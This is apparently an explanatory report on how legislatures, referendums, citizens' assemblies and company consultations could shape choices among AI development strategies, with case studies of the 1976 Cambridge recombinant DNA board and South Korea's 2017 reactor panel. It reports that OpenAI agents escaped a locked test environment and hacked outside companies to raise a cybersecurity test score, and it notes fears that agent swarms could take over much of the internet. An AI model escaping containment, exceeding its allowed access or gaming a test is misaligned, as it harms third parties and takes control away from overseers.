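# Public and Democratic Input into Choices Among AI Development Strategies

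## The strategies in dispute and the ways a public can choose

An AI development strategy is a general approach to building advanced artificial intelligence. It covers how fast to go, whether to stop at some point, who does the work, and who may use the results. The choice of strategy matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of building them. A few companies, most of them American, do that work. Some of them aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

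Democracies have several ways to let people other than AI developers help choose a development strategy. Legislators can pass laws, voters can decide a question by ballot, a few hundred people chosen by lottery can study it, and companies can ask their users. All of these methods face the same difficulty, which is that popular preferences and safety evidence cannot substitute for each other. Popular preferences are what people want, including which risks they would accept for which benefits. Safety evidence is the tests, incidents, forecasts and analysis that bear on how likely and how severe harm is. A survey can find that most people would accept later cures in exchange for a smaller chance of disaster, but it cannot measure that chance. Showing that a model broke out of its test environment does not settle how much risk people should accept.

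### The rival strategies

The argument for full speed is mostly about rivals. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," US President Donald Trump said on 29 September 2026, and he doubted that there would be a second place, as IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On this view, a country that slows down only changes who gets there first, without making the world safer, and the rival Trump has in mind is China. Delay also means that people die who could have been saved. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, does not favour full speed, but he makes this point more vividly than most people who do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it.

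Amodei's own strategy is pacing, in which development continues but developers deliberately limit its speed, usually subject to safety checks. He gives two reasons. First, AI systems have begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he fears that it could move too fast for anyone to understand the results. Second, in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He argues that researchers can learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce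 the risk.

A pause is a temporary halt to some class of training or deployment. Its best-known advocates signed an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They argued that nobody should build such systems until there is reason to be confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely.

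In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the worry about authoritarian states seems to be an argument only against a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause that covered everyone would be desirable. He also finds no explanation for the belief that companies can build AI safely, or for the confidence that Anthropic would notice if they could not. Whether companies can build AI safely seems to be the main disagreement between people who favor pacing and people who favor pausing. Those who think careful engineering makes the risk small will want time to do it, while those who doubt this will want to stop until there is a reason to think otherwise.

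Prohibition goes further, since it has no end date. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Casar said the law must ban "AI too powerful for humans to control", as quoted by Common Dreams in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Some versions are conditional. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would be lifted once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

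Advocates of a joint international project want to end the AI race. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, a multinational consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The consortium would then have no competitors, and its members could share the benefits. The obvious worry is that it would hold a monopoly on something very powerful. OpenAI's leaders have also called for an international organisation, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, but theirs would oversee AI companies and make it possible to slow them down together, while the companies continued to develop AI.

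The dispute over open or restricted release arises with all of these strategies. A developer who releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone run and alter the model. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an open letter from the summer of 2026 whose signatories defend openness as part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology and improving it. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei responded by warning of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments pulling ahead, though he added that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights. Governments can also restrict access. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of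 AI*.

### Who decides now

In 2026 it was mostly company managers who chose among AI development strategies. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models) and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The pause covered only parts of its work on frontier models (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote in a blog post quoted by Axios that no laboratory had solved the control problem well enough to keep going at maximum speed "for much longer".

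Anthropic's slowdown came later and was not a response to an emergency. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 30 November 2026) reported that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was meant to give staff time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, that is, how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei denied that a security incident had caused it (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, much longer than the company will wait on its own while its competitors keep working.

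Employees of the same companies had already asked for help with that problem. On 28 July they published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary; the employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted help because, they said, each company and each country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself (statement reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

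The number of signatures later passed 1,300, but they are a poor guide to opinion in the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the launch-day list, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. In its endorsement, which Mowshowitz also reprinted, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

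Amodei brought that point forward to the present. In an essay published on September 12, he proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised this immediately. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, there would be coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it can be verified.

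Altman agreed within hours and matched the promise on evaluators. Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that he thought research would probably not slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the July attack, which came out of a test inside OpenAI.

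The governments were less receptive. According to the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* read the plan as an attempt to keep China down. Alberto also reports a suspicion that the essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The suspicion may be fair, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. The promise about evaluators has proved hard to keep. Mowshowitz finds that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

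On 29 September, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives committed their companies to internal controls on what models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. No court can enforce the accord, and several executives who attended, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

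None of the accord's four layers limits speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." So seven people in effect chose a strategy of full speed with internal checks, and neither Congress nor voters took part. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offers a reasonable defence of the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It argues that a voluntary commitment can change as fast as the technology, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. But it objects that nobody has said when, or on what grounds, the government may step in.

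On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris containing further pledges. The developers among them committed to disclosing known risks and being able to shut down their models, even during training, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. But Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft in endorsing ten principles that came from a meeting with King Charles III, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* on 4 December.

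AI legislation had largely stalled in the US Congress. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses after midterm elections that, on one reading, showed voters were unhappy about AI (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Amodei's proposals for them include mandatory testing, the waiting period and a power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities outpace its safeguards.

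### How a public can take part

The methods differ in who takes part, what participants learn before they answer, and whether anyone has to act on the answer.

| Mechanism | Who takes part | What they learn first | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Elected members | Hearings, staff research, lobbying; each member decides how much | Law, subject to any veto and to the courts |
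| Referendum | Every eligible voter who turns out, on a policy question | Campaigns and news, sometimes an official guide | Binding or advisory, depending on the constitution |
| Initiative | The same voters, on a proposal that citizens place on the ballot by collecting signatures | The same | Usually binding if it passes |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually some dozens to a few hundred people whom a lottery selects | Days or weeks of evidence, expert questioning and discussion | Usually recommendations |
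| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often several hundred people | Balanced briefings, small-group discussion, questions to experts | None in law; a measure of how opinions changed |
| Opinion poll | A sample, often about a thousand people | Nothing beyond the wording of the question | None in law |
| Company consultation | Users or members of the public whom the company invites | Anything from nothing to a full briefing | Whatever the company decides to adopt |

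Organisers of a citizens' assembly commonly invite a large random set of households, then hold a second lottery among those who accept, balanced so that the members match the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education. This method is called sortition. The members hear evidence, discuss it with the help of trained facilitators and look for recommendations that most of them can support. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, published by DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes such assemblies, cites an OECD database of 733 deliberative processes of this general type between 1986 and October 2023. Governments seldom commit themselves to carrying out an assembly's recommendations, but in a 2021 survey in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, also cited in the guide, majorities of 55 to 71 per cent wanted them to be required to do so.

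A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s, looks similar but measures how participants' answers change. They fill in the same questionnaire privately before and after the event, and do not write anything together. An ordinary opinion poll records only the first set of answers, so it is a better guide to what the public thinks now but a worse guide to what it would think after some study.

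Companies can use any of these designs in their own consultations. Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on forums that have since grown into a consortium of several companies, and Anthropic has asked members of the public about the principles its models should follow. Kris Rose, who worked at Meta at the time, describes both with approval in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026). According to Rose, participants in the forums are asked how companies should design AI technologies. This is a narrower question than how fast companies should build them, or whether they should build them at all.

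A body's organisers set its mandate, which is the question it must answer and the authority its answer will carry. An assembly that may only advise on safeguards, for example, cannot recommend a pause. A related danger is capture, where an interest being judged comes to control the process. A company that picks the question, the briefing and the participants has considerable control before discussion begins. Legislatures and ballot campaigns are also at risk, because legislators face lobbying and campaigns need money.

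### The dispute over who should decide

Robert Dahl, a political theorist at Yale, framed the general question as a choice between democracy and guardianship in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Guardianship, an idea that goes back to Plato, is rule by a minority with special knowledge and virtue. Its defenders point out that passengers do not vote on how to fly the aircraft. Nuclear strategy seemed especially suited to guardianship because the subject was technical and largely secret, and mistakes could kill millions. Dahl thought Americans had in practice already handed these decisions to guardians, without quite deciding to.

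He rejected the guardians' claim, arguing that fitness to govern requires moral understanding, the will to act on it, and technical knowledge, and that training in weapons or strategy supplies only the technical knowledge. How many lives to risk, and for what end, is a moral question on which a physicist has no special standing. Technical knowledge also settles less than experts like to admit, because these decisions involve uncertainty and no science determines how much risk is worth taking. The comparison with pilots and doctors does little to support the guardians either, because a patient who follows a doctor's advice can still leave, whereas people who cede power to guardians may not get it back.

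Dahl accepted that ordinary voters did not understand deterrence. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he proposed choosing about a thousand citizens by lottery to study a single issue for perhaps a year with help from experts. This is close to what is now called a citizens' assembly.

The parallel with frontier AI is close, but the guardians' position is weaker here in one respect. The officials who planned nuclear war answered to an elected president, while the executives who set the pace of AI answer mainly to shareholders and boards. A defender of guardianship can still reply that democracies correct their mistakes by trying again, and that some mistakes with AI might not allow a second try. A vote could be more dangerous than leaving the choice to experts if the public is more complacent than they are, and it could deprive sick people of cures if the public is more fearful.

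Another argument for public input is that people who bear a risk have a claim to a say in whether others impose it on them, regardless of their competence. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could seize much of the internet, those at risk include nearly everyone, most of whom have never bought anything from an AI company and cannot vote in the United States. In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that this reasoning, applied consistently, would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. Robert Nozick had earlier offered the counterexample of a woman with four suitors, who get no vote on whom she marries even though her choice affects all their lives.

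The counterexample is weaker when a decision endangers people, because the suitors have no right to marry her, while people plausibly do have a right not to be endangered by others. But a right to protection does not obviously include a right to vote. Regulators protect pedestrians from drunk drivers without holding a referendum. However, regulators cannot decide how much danger is acceptable without taking a view on what people value, and with AI, people are at risk on both sides, since a patient waiting for a treatment bears the risk of delay.

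The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has made the best-known case against broad participation, in "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023). His target is the demand that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that

- the demand rests on weak grounds, because decisions about AI do not as such call for democratic legitimation in the way that state power does;
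- it is redundant, since legislatures, courts and agencies already govern technology;
- participation uses up time and money, and so creates injustices of its own;
- it is morally short-sighted, because participants overlook things that matter;
- it is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that moved people to call for it.

He is not against democracy in this area. He would rather make the existing administrative and executive bodies more democratic than add new forums.

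The best reply concedes much of his argument, including that not every recommendation algorithm needs an assembly. But the choice between racing, pacing and stopping is one decision, or a few, with consequences that nobody can opt out of. A company that makes it for everyone holds something very like political power, even without holding public office. Members of the public may have moral oversights, but so do executives and legislators. A single well-run assembly also costs little compared with a frontier training run, and organisers can pay members so that poorer people can afford to attend.

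The charge of redundancy is the hardest to settle because it depends on whether existing institutions are doing their job. The US government's main action on the pace of AI development in 2026 was a voluntary accord that did not limit that pace. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue for a global citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, partly because they doubt that Washington or Beijing will ever want to slow down first. If the new Congress passes a binding law on the pace of development, Himmelreich's position will look much stronger, at least for Americans. People in other countries would bear the same risks but still have no vote on the law.

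## Two lay panels that ruled on risky technology: Cambridge in 1976 and South Korea in 2017

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a handful of residents whether it should let Harvard and MIT carry out a disputed kind of genetic research. In 2017 South Korea's government asked several hundred randomly selected citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. Both groups were lay panels, in which non-specialists judge a technical policy question. Each had to say yes or no to a particular project, and each government followed its panel's recommendation.

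### Cambridge halts some genetic research

Molecular biologists were the first to raise the alarm about recombinant DNA research, which puts DNA from one organism into another. In 1974 many of them endorsed postponing some experiments that might be hazardous, and in 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to draft safety guidelines. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a peer-reviewed history of the dispute, notes that by then the organisers had stopped asking whether the research should go ahead and were asking under what conditions it should.

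The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, based its guidelines largely on the Asilomar discussions. The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1 laboratories, the least restrictive, to P4, the most restrictive. Biological containment meant using strains of bacteria or viruses unlikely to spread to humans.

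Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory and announced a public meeting about it in the classified section of a local newspaper, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory, and a weekly paper ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting the university for years, then called public hearings. The first took place on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines.

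The hearings were a poor way to find out how dangerous the research was. Vellucci demanded a guarantee of zero risk, which no scientist could give. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist whose work was at stake, replied that the risks were smaller than those of crossing the street. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast episode that uses tape from the time, includes councillor David Clem explaining that he realised early on he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked at how the guidelines had come about. He disliked that people with a stake in the research were also regulating it. Jonathan King, an MIT molecular biologist who opposed Harvard's plan, told the council that choosing a pipette was a scientific issue, but that going ahead with the research was an issue of social policy. He wanted the people who paid for the work and bore its risks to decide.

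Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work. On 7 July the council instead voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, which critics of the research wrote at the time. Some later histories say that the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, but Time's *Doomsday* also describes a halt to P3 research, to which Harvard and MIT agreed at the council's request. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

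It also voted to set up a citizens' board. Clem recalled in GBH News' *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) that this took the issue away from grandstanding politicians and slowed things down.

### A jury of residents

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter to the council, he explained why he had rejected two other designs (Sullivan, 1976). On a board that mixed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the partisans would have competed to sway everyone else. A board of scientists would have been hard to fill, because the dispute was among scientists and most of those who understood it already had a view.

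He named nine residents:

- the city's health commissioner, as chairman;
- a physician who specialised in infectious diseases;
- a public health nurse and social worker;
- a structural engineer;
- a businessman who had been mayor;
- a former councillor who had chaired the health committee;
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors;
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee;
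- Sheldon Krimsky, associate director of a programme in urban, social and environmental policy at Tufts University.

Later accounts differ on whether the board had seven or eight members. By January its chairman was the former mayor, Daniel Hayes. One official picked all the members rather than drawing them at random, and several came from medicine or public health. According to Scheffler, Krimsky was aligned with Science for the People, the left-wing scientists' group that had campaigned on the issue, so the board was not quite as free of prior views as Sullivan had wanted.

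Sullivan also gave the board a narrow mandate, which was to consider whether P3 research might have "any adverse effect on public health within the City". The board could hire consultants with his approval, ask for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT, inspect plans for laboratories and answer residents' questions. He gave the members the NIH guidelines and material from both sides to start with, but they were free to look further. At least on paper, then, neither the universities nor their critics controlled what the board heard or which experts it heard from.

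The members met twice a week for more than four months. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. *A Controversy On Tape*, a peer-reviewed study of the debate, also describes how they ran the proceedings as a "citizen court" and cross-examined experts for and against the research. According to Scheffler, the research had to be proven safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt".

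This procedure gave lay members a way to deal with scientists who contradicted each other. They could put one side's objection to the other and see whether a serious doubt remained after the answer, without having to work out for themselves how bacteria behave in a sewer. The work was still demanding. One member compared the end of it to a trial in which the jurors reach consensus by wearing one another out, so tiredness may partly explain why the board was unanimous.

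The two sides were also unevenly matched. During the moratorium, researchers at Harvard and MIT set up counters in the street and invited representatives of the council into their laboratories. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument and that the existing data supported them. Cross-examination can expose a weak answer, but it helps less when one side has prepared better.

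### The verdict and the ordinance

In January 1977, the board told the council its verdict that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some added safeguards. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, reported praise from both camps, including from George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it. Vellucci asked for another 90 days of moratorium and got 30.

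Probably the most important safeguard was a rule that all P3 experiments must use host organisms that met a standard called EK2, which in practice meant a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Hayes said that the rule came from a University of Michigan study, and that the board members wanted insurance in case some experiments then restricted to P4 laboratories moved down to P3. Meselson thought the combination of P3 and EK2 strict enough for P4 experiments, and he doubted that any of the other 12 sites with NIH funding had such a rule. So the lay members took a technical measure from experts and decided for themselves how cautiously to use it.

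On 7 February Vellucci tried once more for a complete ban. When that failed he voted for the board's proposals with the other eight councillors, but he filed an affidavit to record his opposition, according to Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) went well beyond the pause that the universities had accepted:

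- It made the NIH guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, including privately funded ones, which the NIH did not control.
- It banned any experiment that needed more protection than P3 with EK2.
- It required institutions to train staff, test their organisms for purity and resistance to antibiotics, try to monitor whether organisms survived in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses.
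- It created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review research proposals and visit laboratories.
- It set a fine of $200 a day for violations and let the health commissioner close a laboratory.

This caused problems for some scientists. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that he could not do research that the NIH rules allowed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard feared delays and used laboratories at Porton Down, in Britain, for an important cloning experiment. The city's new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, was unsympathetic. He wrote that if scientists had no organisms safe enough for an experiment, that seemed like "a motivation to create them."

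Scheffler found that by 1979 the Biohazards Committee had lost too many members to enforce anything, and that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules. The rules came back because Biogen, a new biotechnology firm looking for a site in 1980, preferred strict rules that it knew to the uncertainty in neighbouring cities. The council passed a revised ordinance in 1981, after long negotiations with the company.

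People in Cambridge now credit the hearings with making the city a centre of biotechnology. Phillip Sharp, a co-founder of Biogen, told GBH News that the settled guidelines "took away a lot of uncertainty." The guidelines probably helped, but Biogen's scientific advisers had also insisted on being near Harvard or MIT. The same ordinance might not have attracted any companies to a city without those universities.

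### What the Cambridge board was judging

The board made value judgements, though Sullivan's mandate looks like a question of fact. The board seems to have read it that way, since its report put the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge". But the facts were in dispute, and testimony could not determine how much doubt the city should tolerate. The members were judging that for themselves when they demanded safety beyond all reasonable doubt, or added the EK2 rule "at not much trouble to the researcher", as Hayes put it. They also claimed the right to make such judgements, writing that the "inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not be the place to weigh risks against benefits.

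According to the report, the board members never considered that a ban might cost the universities money or lead researchers to leave. This helped protect the board against capture, but it was possible only because the board was asking just about harm to local health. A panel considering a pause in AI development would have to weigh the harms of delay, which would give developers a legitimate reason to raise them.

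George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was a student in Gilbert's group, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidental release and overlooked deliberate misuse. Members of a citizens' board cannot be expected to think of every danger, but the narrow mandate also gave them little reason to consider misuse.

Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research since the verdict, in Cambridge or anywhere else. That is reassuring about the technology but weaker evidence that the board judged well, because a careless panel that said yes after one afternoon would have had the same record. The conditions placed on the research are better evidence. The board allowed experiments for which a tested safeguard existed and ruled out more dangerous ones. The city then had a committee that could recommend changes as federal rules developed.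 If the early experiments had gone badly, the health commissioner could have shut them down, though that would have been too late if an organism had already escaped and spread.

### South Korea asks 471 citizens about two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to halt construction of Shin-Gori 5 and 6 (also spelled Shin-Kori), two reactors near the port city of Busan. By then the builders had completed 29.5 per cent of the work and spent 1.6 trillion won, about $1.4 billion, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Moon's government appointed a commission to organise three months of public deliberation instead of simply cancelling the project, and he promised to respect the commission's recommendation, Aju Daily reported.

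As in Cambridge, the government paused the project while the public considered it. The operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, suspended construction and expected three months of maintaining the equipment and the site to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

The commission used a form of deliberative poll, starting with a large survey of public opinion and then recruiting a panel. According to Participedia, a reference site on public participation, the commission invited 500 people, and 478 came to an orientation on 16 September. On 28 September it posted them a 70-page sourcebook. They met for a final three-day session from 13 to 15 October, and 471 of them voted. Very few people dropped out, which matters because a panel can become unrepresentative if bored or disillusioned members leave.

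The sourcebook had four chapters. The commission wrote the first, on the procedure, and the second, on the science of nuclear power and its history in Korea. Major stakeholders on each side wrote the other two, which argued for and against finishing the reactors. Having each side write its own chapter prevents opponents or officials from weakening its case. But participants need some way to tell who is right when advocates contradict each other. In Cambridge the board could call for more evidence. The Korean participants also heard and questioned experts, but they relied heavily on the commission's chapter on nuclear power for an account that was not meant to persuade them. Any bias in that chapter would have been more dangerous than bias in the advocates' chapters, which readers knew to discount.

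On 20 October the commission announced that 59.5 per cent had voted to finish the reactors and 40.5 per cent to stop for good, as Jung (2017) reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*. For a simple random sample of 471 people, the margin of error would be about 4.4 percentage points either way, so another draw of similar citizens would very probably have given the same answer. But people who give up a weekend and several weeks of reading may differ from people who do not, and the margin of error does not cover that difference.

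Moon kept his promise to respect the panel's decision. He said that the government would "quickly resume" construction and asked supporters of his election pledge to accept the outcome too, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. His acceptance was convincing partly because he had wanted the opposite result.

A separate majority of the panel wanted the country to reduce its reliance on nuclear power, so the vote to finish Shin-Gori 5 and 6 was compatible with Moon's broader aim of moving away from nuclear energy. Since 2018 a citizen monitoring group has observed the construction and made suggestions, according to The Asia Business Daily. This group is less independent than the original panel, because its members are openly recruited from the surrounding regions and the operator they monitor held the inauguration ceremony for the group's fifth intake.

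### How much deliberation changed people's minds

Support for finishing the reactors grew between the first survey and the fourth. The final shares add up to 100 per cent, so nobody remained undecided, and at least part of the growth probably came from undecided people choosing a side. The rise alone does not show whether any opponents also changed their minds.

A smaller Korean deliberation in 2020, on whether to build more storage for spent fuel at the Wolseong nuclear plant, shows how much a group's opinion can shift. The organisers selected 145 residents of Gyeongju, the host city, from a random pool of 3,000, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee*. Support for more storage rose from 58.6 per cent at the orientation to 81.4 per cent three weeks later, when 11.0 per cent were opposed and 7.6 per cent were unsure.

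The Asia Business Daily reported in *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown* that support had already reached 80 per cent when the final discussion meeting began, so nearly all of the shift came during the study period before it. If this pattern is typical, the people who write and select the study materials have more influence than the people who run the discussion, and critics judging whether a deliberation was fair should begin with the materials.

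Opponents of the storage project called the process invalid, complaining that the organisers had rushed it and excluded the citizens of neighbouring Ulsan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*. Even perfect briefings would not have resolved the complaint about Ulsan, because a lottery among one city's residents gives no voice to people outside the city who share the risk, however well it represents the city itself.

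There is decent evidence that informed deliberation can greatly change opinion on a technical yes-or-no question. It is less clear that it moves people towards the truth. The panels in Cambridge, at Shin-Gori and at Wolseong all ended up in favour of going ahead. Perhaps the evidence supported all three projects, but it may also be that fear fades as a technology becomes familiar, or that a project's promoters usually have more expertise to draw on. Three cases are too few to choose between these explanations, and in none of them did a lay panel tell a powerful developer to stop.

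### Whether the money already spent decided the Korean result

The 1,600 billion won was already spent however the panel voted, so in strict economic terms it should not have affected the decision. But the work it had paid for should have, because a country that finishes a part-built reactor pays only the remaining cost and gets the whole output, which is a much better deal than starting from an empty site. So someone could reasonably oppose all new reactors and still want to complete these two.

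A majority of the 471 participants voted to finish the reactors and a majority also wanted less nuclear power, so some must have held both views. They may have reasoned along these lines, but we can't tell from the votes. A participant might also have thought the reactors safe, worried about jobs or electricity supply, and preferred renewable energy in the long run. The construction already done probably helped the winning side, but it did not make the result inevitable, since two in five participants voted to abandon the project. Measuring its effect would have required asking the same people about an identical reactor that nobody had begun to build.

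This is a reason to consult people early. Sullivan's board met before Harvard had its P3 laboratory, although MIT already had some P3 space. The Korean panel met after nearly a third of the construction was complete. If a company has already built the data centre and trained the model, a panel deciding whether to allow its release will face a choice similar to the Korean panel's, after much of the money has been spent and when the benefits are near. Refusal is a more ordinary option for a panel that meets before training begins.

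### How far the cases resemble a choice about frontier AI

Cambridge is the closer precedent. Eminent scientists disagreed about harms nobody had yet observed, and the people who wanted to do the research had a large part in writing the safety rules. The city also had to consider competition. Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who steered the proposals through, thought Cambridge could not stop the research because scientists would carry on in the basements of a nearby town, and Gilbert did go to another country.

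The rest of the world lost little from a cautious decision in Cambridge, because other laboratories could continue. A global pause in frontier AI would deliberately stop work everywhere, so a mistaken pause would do much more harm. A pause in one country would be more like the Cambridge moratorium. It could protect people there from local accidents, but not from a model built elsewhere that operates over the internet. The chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee saw the same problem in 1976, when he asked why anybody was talking only about Cambridge, since an escaped organism could spread across the world.

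The Korean decision involved more money and affected a whole country, but it was simpler in other ways. Nuclear engineers had decades of experience with working reactors, and the president could order construction to stop or resume. No government has that control over every frontier AI developer. Nobody has operated a superintelligence either, so experts could tell an AI panel much less about how large the risk is.

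The Cambridge board could also use the NIH's containment levels. It could approve work at P3 with EK2 and reject anything more dangerous, and a laboratory inspector could check compliance. A panel that voted to "slow down AI" would leave others to define the limits and decide how to check them. Its answer would be as usable as Cambridge's only if it ruled on a definite class of training runs or deployments, with tests that an outsider could carry out.

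Sullivan named his board in August 1976, and the council passed the ordinance six months later, which is quick for a careful public process. If a government had appointed a similar board just after OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in July 2026, the law would have followed in January 2027, after the White House accord and the Paris declaration. The bacteria did not change noticeably while the Cambridge board was meeting, but an AI panel would have to expect the models to change during its hearings. It might therefore do better to set conditions for future models than to rule on current ones.

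## Two referendums on contested technology: Swedish nuclear power in 1980 and Swiss genetic engineering in 2005

Unlike Cambridge and South Korea, which each referred a disputed technology to a small panel, Sweden and Switzerland put theirs to the whole electorate. Swedes voted on the future of nuclear power in March 1980, and the Swiss voted in November 2005 on whether to ban farmers from growing genetically modified (GM) crops for five years. Neither vote settled the matter. Swedish politicians argued for thirty years about what the voters had meant, and the Swiss parliament has repeatedly extended the ban.

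### How three options reached the Swedish ballot

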